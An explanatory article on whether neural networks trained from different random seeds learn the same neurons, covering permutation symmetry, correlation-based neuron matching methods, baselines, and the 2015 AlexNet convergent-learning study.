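# Do neural networks trained from different random seeds learn the same neurons?

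## Neurons, random seeds and what a match would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and tunes them on data. If engineers train two networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights, the networks usually perform about equally well, but their weights look nothing alike when compared position by position. If one network has a neuron that responds to curved edges, or to the word "on", the other may still have a neuron that does the same job elsewhere in the layer, or it may do the job in some other way. Researchers have looked for such matching neurons in image classifiers since 2015, and later in language models.

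### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result separately. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear map. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, and its value on a particular input is its activation.

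Most of the networks in the matching experiments use one of two nonlinear functions. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The Gaussian error linear unit, or GeLU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), is a smoother version of ReLU. It is defined as GeLU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GeLU turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, while ReLU turns them into 1 and 0.

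Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), its weighted sums plus bias are 1, −2, 0 and 2, so its activations are 1, 0, 0 and 2. The list (1, 0, 0, 2) is the neuron's activation vector over those inputs. In real experiments, the vector covers thousands of images or millions of words. Comparisons between networks mostly use these vectors because they show what a neuron responds to and don't depend on its position in the layer.

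In a convolutional layer of an image network, a small filter slides across the picture and produces a grid of values, one per position. Researchers usually count this whole grid, called a channel, as one neuron.

### What a seed fixes

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. In training, those numbers set the starting weights and often the order of the training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both together when they trained 45 new language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the seed controlled less. It set the starting weights and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), but every run used the same data order.

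Changing either the starting weights or the data order is enough to send training down a different path. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had final losses with a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. The two also seem to interact. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, and pretrained a model for each of the ninety new combinations. How well a seed's original model generalised after fine-tuning was almost uncorrelated with how well its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12), or its data order with other starting weights (0.02). Each combination was run only once, so the evidence is weak, but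 it suggests that a seed does well because its particular starting weights and data order work well together.

A seed also doesn't determine everything about a training run. Three released versions of the language model Pythia-160M were supposed to have new starting weights, but they had the same starting weights and data order as the original. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that their final weights were nevertheless about as far from the original's as those of runs with a different data order. Training had amplified some other small difference between the runs.

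### Neurons inside a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, and they need a little more anatomy. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Each block of the network computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. A block has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer, then works on each position separately, and this is where the neurons are. For a normalised residual-stream vector x, the layer computes

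MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here σ is the nonlinear function (GeLU in the GPT-2 models common in this literature), W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and b_in and b_out are biases. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate neuron j. Column j of W_out is the vector that neuron j adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Two neurons can therefore be compared by their inputs or their outputs. GPT-2 medium, a model of a few hundred million parameters, has 98,304 of these neurons, 4,096 in each of 24 layers. Newer models such as Llama 3 use a gated variant of the formula, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

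The residual stream also has coordinates, but no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "neuron" only for the outputs of an elementwise nonlinearity and calls everything else a "unit" or "dimension". Other work uses the word "neuron" more loosely.

### Why neuron 7 need not match neuron 7

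Swapping neurons 7 and 12 in one layer of a trained network, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, does not change the network's function. Later layers receive the same sums as before, with two terms in a different order. This property is called permutation symmetry, and *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

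The algebra is short. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace W_in by P W_in, b_in by P b_in, and W_out by W_out Pᵀ, where Pᵀ undoes the reordering. Because σ acts on each entry separately, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and the new layer computes

W_out Pᵀ σ(P W_in x + P b_in) + b_out = W_out Pᵀ P σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Since Pᵀ P is the identity, this is the original layer. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives the same argument for a network of any depth, and notes that it also applies to the channels of convolutional networks. One MLP layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, which can be ordered in 4,096 factorial equivalent ways, a number with about 13,000 digits. Because the starting weights are random, training is no more likely to reach one ordering than another. Comparing neuron 7 in one network with neuron 7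 in another is therefore pointless, and any fair comparison has to search for matching neurons first.

Reordering is a special case of a linear map. Other linear maps, such as rotations, are generally not as harmless, because applying them before ReLU can give a different result from applying them after. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons whose values before the nonlinearity are z = (1, −1). Swapping the two entries and then applying ReLU gives (0, 1), and so does applying ReLU first and then swapping. Rotating z by 45 degrees counterclockwise gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. But applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0.71, 0.71).

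| Operation on z = (1, −1) | Operation first, then ReLU | ReLU first, then operation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which invertible linear maps, applied before various nonlinear functions, can be replaced by a linear map applied after them. For the older, S-shaped sigmoid, only reorderings of the neurons qualify. ReLU also allows each neuron to be scaled by its own positive factor. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. GeLU doesn't allow this scaling, because doubling its input multiplies the output by 2.3 at z = 1 but by 0.29 at z = −1, and no single rescaling of the outgoing weights can undo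 both.

A layer has a privileged basis if its architecture or training treats the coordinate axes differently from a random rotation of them. MLP neurons have one because of the nonlinearity. In theory the residual stream does not, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that its coordinates are not arbitrary in practice.

### Features, and neurons that mix them

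A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this edge curves left" or "this text is in French". Researchers usually model it as a direction in a layer's activation space. If that direction runs along one neuron's axis, the neuron represents the feature. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that it does not guarantee this.

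Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the toy example of a model with 100 neurons, each of which responds to something in Python code and something in romance novels. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a toy model in which five features had to share two dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, the model arranged all five as the points of a pentagon, with some interference between neighbours. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Superposition matters for matching neurons because two networks could represent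 the same features but mix them differently across their neurons.

### Same behaviour, same information, same neurons

Saying that two networks "learned the same thing" can mean that they behave alike, carry the same information, or have the same neurons. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

Networks behave alike when their outputs are similar, and the standard for similarity can be loose or strict. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely consistent across seeds, with only two clear outliers among their runs. The models agreed much less on individual answers. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models from different seeds ended at about 0.5. Models with equal pretraining loss can also differ in ways that appear only after further training. In *Representation Lottery*, fine-tuned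 copies of the better pretrained models all scored at least 0.31 on the study's measure of generalisation, while copies of the worse ones scored at most 0.10.

Whether two networks carry the same information is a question about whole layers, and researchers can test it by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on a layer's activations. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven language tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, and the scores were similar across seeds. But a probe can combine all of a layer's coordinates with any weights, so we can learn little about single neurons from its success.

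Two networks can contain the same information in a layer without sharing any of its individual coordinates. In an idealised case, one network has a layer with no nonlinearity and two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. A second network has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees, and its next weight matrix reverses the rotation. The outputs are identical and a probe does equally well on both layers, but no coordinate of the rotated layer correlates with any coordinate of the original at more than 0.71. With 4,096 coordinates mixed evenly, the maximum correlation falls to 1/64, or about 0.016.

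Nonlinear networks allow less freedom, but still a good deal. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer and more neurons than the task requires. Such a network can split one neuron into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them, or carry extra neurons whose contributions cancel, without changing its function. They built networks that compute exactly the same function even though the patterns of similarity between inputs in their hidden layers are nearly uncorrelated, so equal behaviour does not establish that neurons match. They also found networks that have highly correlated patterns but compute different functions, which means that a close match in one layer does not establish equal behaviour.

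The matching experiments test whether two networks have the same neurons, which requires that a particular neuron in one network have a partner in the other that rises and falls on the same inputs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) call this "implementation" universality and distinguish it from networks producing the same outputs, following the same algorithm, or representing the same information. The claim can also be partly true, since some of a layer's neurons may have close partners while the rest have none.

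### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability researchers study a network's internals to work out what it computes. Much of the early work examined one neuron at a time, which was slow because people had to look at what activated each neuron, propose an explanation and test it. If the same neurons form in every training run, explanations from one network can be reused for others. Gurnee and colleagues mention the hope of a "periodic table" of neural circuits that researchers could consult when studying a new model. If every run produces its own neurons, the findings from a careful study of one network's neurons apply mainly to that network, and automated methods that researchers can rerun on each new model seem more worthwhile.

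Recurrence might also help to sort neurons within a single model. A neuron that appears in run after run is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights, and Gurnee and colleagues expected such neurons to be easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues build recurrence into one of their working definitions of a feature, which is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to.

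Because so many neurons are polysemantic, much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of learned directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to account almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. That explanation is about as compact as those built from autoencoder features, so there is again a practical reason to ask whether a retrained copy of the model would use the same 200 neurons. We can't tell from this result, because a neuron can help explain one model without having a counterpart in another.

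Gurnee and colleagues compared models trained from different random seeds because they assumed that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model, smaller than a change of size, architecture or training data. If that is right, the share of neurons that match across seeds is a rough upper limit on the share we should expect to match between models that differ in more than their seed.

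## How neurons from two networks are paired and scored

To find which neurons in network A have counterparts in network B, most studies run both trained networks on the same inputs and record each neuron's activations. They compute the correlation between every neuron in A and every candidate in B, use the correlations to pair neurons, and average over the pairs to get a score. Many then compare the score with a baseline, because even unrelated neurons can correlate somewhat. Researchers' choices in these steps affect the result, so a figure such as "5% of neurons match" means little unless we know what they chose.

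### Correlating activation vectors

Each neuron produces one value per token in a language model, and one value per position per image in a convolutional layer. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, used all 50,000 images of a standard validation set. The first layer of their networks had 55 × 55 positions, so each neuron's activation vector had about 151 million entries. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, kept only the central position of each image in their convolutional network, so each vector had 50,000 entries.

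Researchers also have to decide which layers of the other network to search for a neuron's partner. Li and colleagues searched only the same layer, so each first-layer neuron had 96 candidates. Gurnee and colleagues searched every layer, which gave each neuron in GPT-2 medium 98,304 candidates.

The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation. For neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other, with activation vectors vᵢ and vⱼ, it is

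ρᵢⱼ = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. For example, the activation vector (1, 0, 0, 2) has a correlation of 1 with (3, 1, 1, 5), which is the same vector doubled, with 1 added to each entry. Its correlation with (0, 2, 1, 0) is −0.82. Matching studies generally look for the largest positive correlation, so a neuron's exact opposite doesn't count as its partner.

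Pearson correlation ignores scale, which suits ReLU networks because the scale of their neurons is arbitrary. It is also cheap to compute on large datasets. Storing the activations of two GPT-2 medium models over 100 million tokens would take about 39 terabytes at two bytes per value. (Gurnee and colleagues give 36 petabytes, which looks like a slip in the unit.) They avoided this by processing the text in batches and keeping only running totals. For activations x and y over n tokens, the correlation equals

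(Σxy − n x̄ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n x̄²) √(Σy² − n ȳ²))

where x̄ and ȳ are the means. The program therefore needs only each neuron's sum and sum of squares, plus one sum of products for each pair.

Correlation can miss relationships that are not linear. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and y is x². Then y depends entirely on x, but their correlation is 0. Mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one variable from the value of the other, detects this kind of dependence. It is defined as

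I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values a and b. It is 0 if the variables are independent, and 0.92 bits in the example. Unlike a search for the largest positive correlation, it also counts exact opposites as a perfect match.

Real activations are continuous, so researchers have to estimate these probabilities. Li and colleagues took 60,000 random samples and sorted each neuron's activations into bins that each held 5% of the values, with a special bin for the many values at or near zero. When they matched neurons by mutual information, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer were the same as with correlation, so they relied on correlation, which is simpler and faster. Most later studies have also used correlation, although some methods for merging networks compare the neurons' weights instead.

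### Semi-matching and one-to-one matching

Suppose networks A and B have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Semi-matching pairs each neuron in A with its most correlated neuron in B, even if that neuron is already paired. A1 and A2 both pair with B1, and A3 pairs with B3. The average correlation is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.40) / 3, or 0.72.

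One-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once and makes the total correlation as high as possible. Three neurons can be paired with three others in six ways, and the best is A1 with B1, A2 with B2, and A3 with B3. The average is now (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.40) / 3, or 0.53. The score falls because A1 and A2 have the same best partner and only one of them can be paired with it. A one-to-one score cannot exceed the semi-matching score, because semi-matching also allows the one-to-one pairs.

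Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in their image classifiers. The two methods chose the same partner for most neurons, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. They suggested that two networks may have different numbers of neurons doing the same job. If one network has six neurons for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. A neuron with a poor one-to-one match may therefore still have a similar neuron in the other network.

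A different weakness of semi-matching is that its score depends on the direction of the comparison. If we start from B in the example, the best correlations are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.40, so the average is 0.53 instead of 0.72. B2 has no close counterpart in A, but the score from A doesn't reflect this because no neuron in A has B2 as its best match.

Layers of realistic size have too many one-to-one matchings to check them all. Finding the best one is a standard optimisation problem, called the assignment problem, and efficient algorithms exist to solve it.

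### Soft matching

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction by letting a neuron's weight be split among several partners. For networks X and Y with N_X and N_Y neurons, their score is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the weight on the pairing of neuron i in X with neuron j in Y. The weights cannot be negative. They must add up to 1/N_X for each neuron of X and 1/N_Y for each neuron of Y, so every neuron in a network counts equally and the total weight is 1.

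Khosla and Williams explain this as a transport problem. Each neuron in X is a warehouse with 1/N_X units of goods, and each neuron in Y is a warehouse that needs 1/N_Y units. P is a shipping plan, and shipping costs more between neurons that respond less alike. If the cost is the squared distance between activation vectors, after centring them and scaling them to length 1, the cost equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two neurons, so the cheapest plan has the highest total correlation. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) interprets the weights in P as probabilities, which makes the soft matching score the expected correlation of a pair of neurons drawn at random according to P.

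When the two layers have the same size, at least one of the best soft matchings assigns each neuron's whole weight to a single neuron in the other layer. Soft matching therefore gives the same score as one-to-one matching, which is 0.53 in the three-neuron example.

The methods differ more when the networks differ in size. Khosla and Williams give an example with two networks of three neurons, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a third network, Z, that has six neurons and contains a copy of every neuron in both. Semi-matching gives a score of 0 for X and Y, but a score of 1 for each of them with Z. Someone who saw only the two perfect scores might conclude that X and Y are alike. Semi-matching makes a very wide network look similar to almost any other network, because every neuron has so many possible matches. A version of one-to-one matching that leaves the surplus neurons of Z unpaired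 has the same problem. The similarities in this example are not strictly Pearson correlations, because Khosla and Williams scaled the activation vectors to length 1 but did not subtract the means.

Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5 because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in X. Each neuron in X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can take only 1/6. The remaining 1/6 has to go to a neuron copied from Y, where the similarity is 0. The total is therefore 3 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.5.

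| Method | A to B | B to A | X to Z | Z to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching | 0.72 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One-to-one matching | 0.53 | 0.53 | not defined | not defined |
| Soft matching | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Soft matching gives the same result in both directions. Its distance version also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both very close to a third cannot be far from each other. Its main drawback is computing time, which grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of neurons. Comparing two whole 24-layer models would therefore take more than 13,000 times as long as comparing two single layers. Semi-matching only needs the largest entry in each row of the correlation matrix. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, matching layers and the neurons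 within them at the same time.

### Selection bias

A neuron's best correlation is the largest of many, and the largest of many random numbers can be high by luck. Suppose a neuron in A is unrelated to all N candidates in B, and we measure correlations over T independent samples. Each correlation will be close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. The largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln N), so the best of the N correlations is about

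√(2 ln N / T)

For the 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium, this is 0.15 at T = 1,000 and 0.0005 at T = 100 million. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived a more exact version, in which the square of the best correlation (ignoring signs) is about (2 ln N − ln ln N) / T. This gives a best correlation of 0.14 at T = 1,000. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that with a fixed number of samples, the best correlation can get close to 1 as the number of unrelated candidates grows.

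Small studies can remove this bias by choosing partners on one set of inputs and scoring them on another. A partner that looked good by luck will then have an average correlation of about 0. Longon and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats this over five splits of the data and averages the results.

Held-out scoring hardly matters with 100 million tokens, even though neighbouring tokens come from the same text and so aren't independent. Gurnee and colleagues divided their text into stretches of 512 tokens. If each stretch counted as only one sample, there would still be about 195,000 samples, and the formula would give 0.01.

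### The rotated baseline and excess correlation

Two networks trained on the same data carry much of the same information, so a neuron in A may correlate with many arbitrary mixtures of the neurons in B. More data cannot remove these correlations because they are real, even though they have nothing to do with individual neurons.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the activations in a layer of B vary equally in k independent directions, and a neuron in A responds to some mixture of them. The best of N random mixtures of B's neurons will correlate with that neuron at about √(2 ln N / k). This is the formula for selection bias, with the number of directions replacing the number of samples. For N = 4,096 and k = 100, the correlation is about 0.4, regardless of how many tokens we use.

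*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different seeds, and found clear evidence of shared structure that single coordinates do not show. When a sparse autoencoder trained on one version was applied to the others, its features barely correlated, with average correlations of 0.01 to 0.08 at different places in the network. After a rotation that aligned the networks, the averages rose to between 0.25 and 0.44.

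Researchers use a rotated baseline to test whether neurons match better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do. They randomly mix the activations within each layer of B, find the mixture that best matches each neuron in A, and measure how much lower the correlation is than with B's original neurons. Khosla and Williams used exact random rotations. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, which is only approximately a rotation. The approximation is good for a layer of 4,096 neurons because two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016.

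Gurnee and colleagues then define the excess correlation of neuron i in model a as

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

where M is the set of other models, |M| is how many there are, and the sum runs over each model m in M. The first maximum is the neuron's best correlation with any neuron in model m, and the second is its best correlation with any coordinate of the rotated version of m. Suppose a neuron's best correlations with four other models are 0.80, 0.76, 0.72 and 0.68, and its baseline is 0.20 for each. The averages are 0.74 and 0.20, so the excess correlation is 0.54.

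Because the measure is an average, a neuron could score well without having a partner in every model. For example, a neuron with best correlations of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.15 would have an excess of 0.55. This seems uncommon in practice, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the best correlations of high-scoring neurons varied little from model to model. Nandan, Chou and colleagues avoid the issue in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) by calculating the excess separately for each pair of models.

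The baseline is also stricter for some neurons than for others. A mixture of thousands of neurons tends to have a bell-shaped distribution. A neuron that is either on or off, and is on for one token in a thousand, cannot have a correlation above about 0.11 with a bell-shaped variable, whatever the two respond to. Its baseline is therefore low, and nearly all of its correlation with a real partner counts as excess. This is reasonable for testing whether neurons are special compared with mixtures, but two neurons' excess correlations can differ partly because one activates more rarely than the other.

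### Where to draw the line

To report what share of neurons match, researchers have to choose a threshold. Both Gurnee and colleagues and Nandan and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle singles out that value. Nandan and colleagues also tried other thresholds on the latest of the GPT-2 small checkpoints they studied:

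| Excess correlation above | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.33% |
| 0.5 | 5.71% |
| 0.6 | 2.41% |

The share falls by a factor of almost five between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. Most of the other conclusions did not depend on the threshold. For example, the share rose during training at all three thresholds. Comparisons at a fixed threshold are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

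Studies also apply their thresholds to different quantities. Li and colleagues counted AlexNet neurons whose correlation with a partner was above 0.5, without subtracting a baseline. A neuron with a correlation of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.2 would pass that test, but its excess correlation is only 0.4. We therefore can't compare their percentages directly with those for language models.

### What correlation can get wrong

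A few very large activations can dominate a correlation. Suppose two neurons produce unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1 on 999 tokens, and both jump to 100 on one other token. Their correlation over all 1,000 tokens is about 0.91, but without that one token it is about 0. Gurnee and colleagues left out padding, newlines and the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which removes some possible sources of such spikes.

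Rare spikes can be meaningful, because a neuron that detects a rare feature should be quiet most of the time and strongly active when the feature appears. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to behave this way, while most other neurons had activations close to a normal distribution before the nonlinearity. The correlations of the best-matched neurons therefore often depend on relatively few tokens. Fan and colleagues warn that the largest chance correlation is sensitive to extreme values in the data, so the formula for selection bias may be too optimistic for these neurons.

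Even when two neurons' activations have a correlation of 0.9, a linear prediction of one from the other still leaves 19% of the variance unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that a single model often contains several neurons that look like duplicates, and suggested that these may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. The same could be true of matched neurons in different networks.

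The correlation is undefined for a dead neuron. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum plus bias is negative on every input, its activation is always 0, so its standard deviation is 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0. Researchers can either remove such neurons or count them as failures to match. If 10 of 100 neurons are dead and the other 90 have an average correlation of 0.60, the score is 0.60 with the dead neurons removed and 0.54 with them counted as 0. Longon and colleagues, who also matched the features of sparse autoencoders, removed any feature that was inactive throughout at least one of their five data subsets. For the image classifiers they studied, this removed less than about 3% of features. A neuron that activates on only one input has a defined correlation, but it depends almost entirely on the other neuron's activation on that input.

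Low correlations can also be misleading because of superposition. Longon and colleagues consider two networks that represent the same uncorrelated features but distribute them differently among their neurons. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature, and its best partner mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58. With n features in the mixture, it is 1/√n. Mixing in both networks can lower the score further. Suppose one network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, all with equal weights. Each neuron then shares at most one of its two features with any neuron in the other network, so no correlation is above 0.5.

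## Four AlexNets trained from different seeds

Research on matching neurons began in 2015, when Li and colleagues compared four image classifiers. The networks were close copies of AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The original design split some layers in half so that training could run on two graphics cards. Li and colleagues removed the split because they wanted to study only groups of neurons that form by themselves.

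Li and colleagues trained all four networks from different random starting weights on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks' first guesses were right for 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images, close to the original AlexNet's 59.3%. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks had reached such similar accuracy with the same neurons. They suggested that the answer could also have practical uses, since engineers might be able to average the weights of separately trained networks after pairing up their neurons.

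### Matches in each layer

The published match rates come from two of the four networks, Net1 and Net2. For each neuron in Net1, Li and colleagues looked for a partner in the same layer of Net2, by semi-matching and by one-to-one matching. In conv1, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The image patches that most strongly activated each neuron looked nearly the same within the best pairs, while the worst-matched neurons had no visible counterpart.

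The averages below come from the code notebook that Li and colleagues released, and the last column from their paper.

| Layer | Neurons | Average correlation, semi-matching | Average correlation, one-to-one | Neurons with the same partner under both | Neurons with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% | 63% |
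| conv4 | 384 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% | 75% |

Across the five layers, about 35% of the 1,376 neurons had a partner with a correlation above 0.5.

Li and colleagues describe the pattern across layers inconsistently. In the main text they write that the matches are best in conv1 and conv5 and worse in between, but in a figure caption they write that the networks are most alike in conv1 and least alike in conv4. The numbers support the caption. Matches improve a little from conv4 to conv5, but conv5 is still the second-worst layer on both averages and on the share of neurons without a partner.

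The 0.5 threshold makes the two deepest layers look more different than they are. Their average correlations differ by only about 0.05, but the share of neurons that pass the threshold is three times as high in conv5 (25%) as in conv4 (8%). With a threshold of 0.3, the share of conv4 neurons that fail to pass would have been much lower than 92%.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared dozens of vision models and also found that similarity between seeds was highest in the early layers. It fell gradually with depth. They don't describe a rise near the end, so the small rise in conv5 may be peculiar to AlexNet or to this pair of networks.

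Li and colleagues concluded that some neurons are rare and "not always learned", but rarity is hard to establish from one pair of networks. A Net1 neuron with no partner in Net2 might have close partners in Net3 and Net4, in which case it would be common and Net2 would be the exception. They had trained Net3 and Net4, but they reported match rates only for Net1 and Net2.

### Predicting a neuron from several others

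A neuron without a single good partner may still correspond to a combination of neurons. To test this, Li and colleagues trained what they call a mapping layer, which predicts each neuron in Net2 as a weighted sum of the neurons in the same layer of Net1:

ŷⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in Net1, ŷⱼ is the predicted activation of neuron j in Net2, and Wⱼᵢ is a weight. In a convolutional layer, the prediction for one position in the image uses only Net1's activations at the same position. Training chooses the weights that minimise

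Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² + λ Σᵢⱼ |Wⱼᵢ|

averaged over the images. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges for each weight in proportion to its size. A weight that reduces the error by less than it costs goes to exactly zero, so raising λ leaves fewer neurons in each prediction. Statisticians call this method the LASSO. One-to-one matching is the extreme case in which each prediction uses one neuron and no two predictions use the same one.

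Before training, Li and colleagues rescaled all the neurons to have the same variance, because otherwise the most active ones would have dominated the total error. They then trained mapping layers with six values of λ, and obtained these average errors:

| λ | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.478 | 0.484 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.169 | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
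| 10⁻⁴ | 0.162 | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.172 | 0.392 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.436 |
| 10⁻² | 0.484 | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.477 |

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 10⁻³ removed most of the weights but barely changed the error compared with no penalty. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a slightly larger penalty of 10⁻²·⁶, which left an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction and an error of 0.235. For conv2 they kept 10⁻³, which left an average of 2.5 neurons per prediction. Some of the neurons included in these averages contribute very little. In one conv1 example from their notebook, three Net1 neurons predict a Net2 neuron, but their weights have sizes of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.008, so the third contributes little.

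Under the two heaviest penalties, the error in most layers is close to 0.5 and barely changes when the penalty grows tenfold, which suggests that nearly all the weights were already zero. A mapping that predicts nothing should also have an error of roughly 0.5, because Caffe, the software that Li and colleagues used, halves squared errors by default. If 0.5 is the right baseline, the 4.7-neuron predictions removed a little over half of the error in conv1, but the 2.5-neuron predictions removed only about a quarter in conv2. So in conv2, a few neurons predict about as well as this study's dense mapping did, but neither predicts very well.

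In conv3 to conv5 the predictions were poor even without a penalty. Li and colleagues did not know why and left these layers out of the rest of the analysis. They suggest that the networks may represent different things in these layers, or that training may have failed to find a good mapping.

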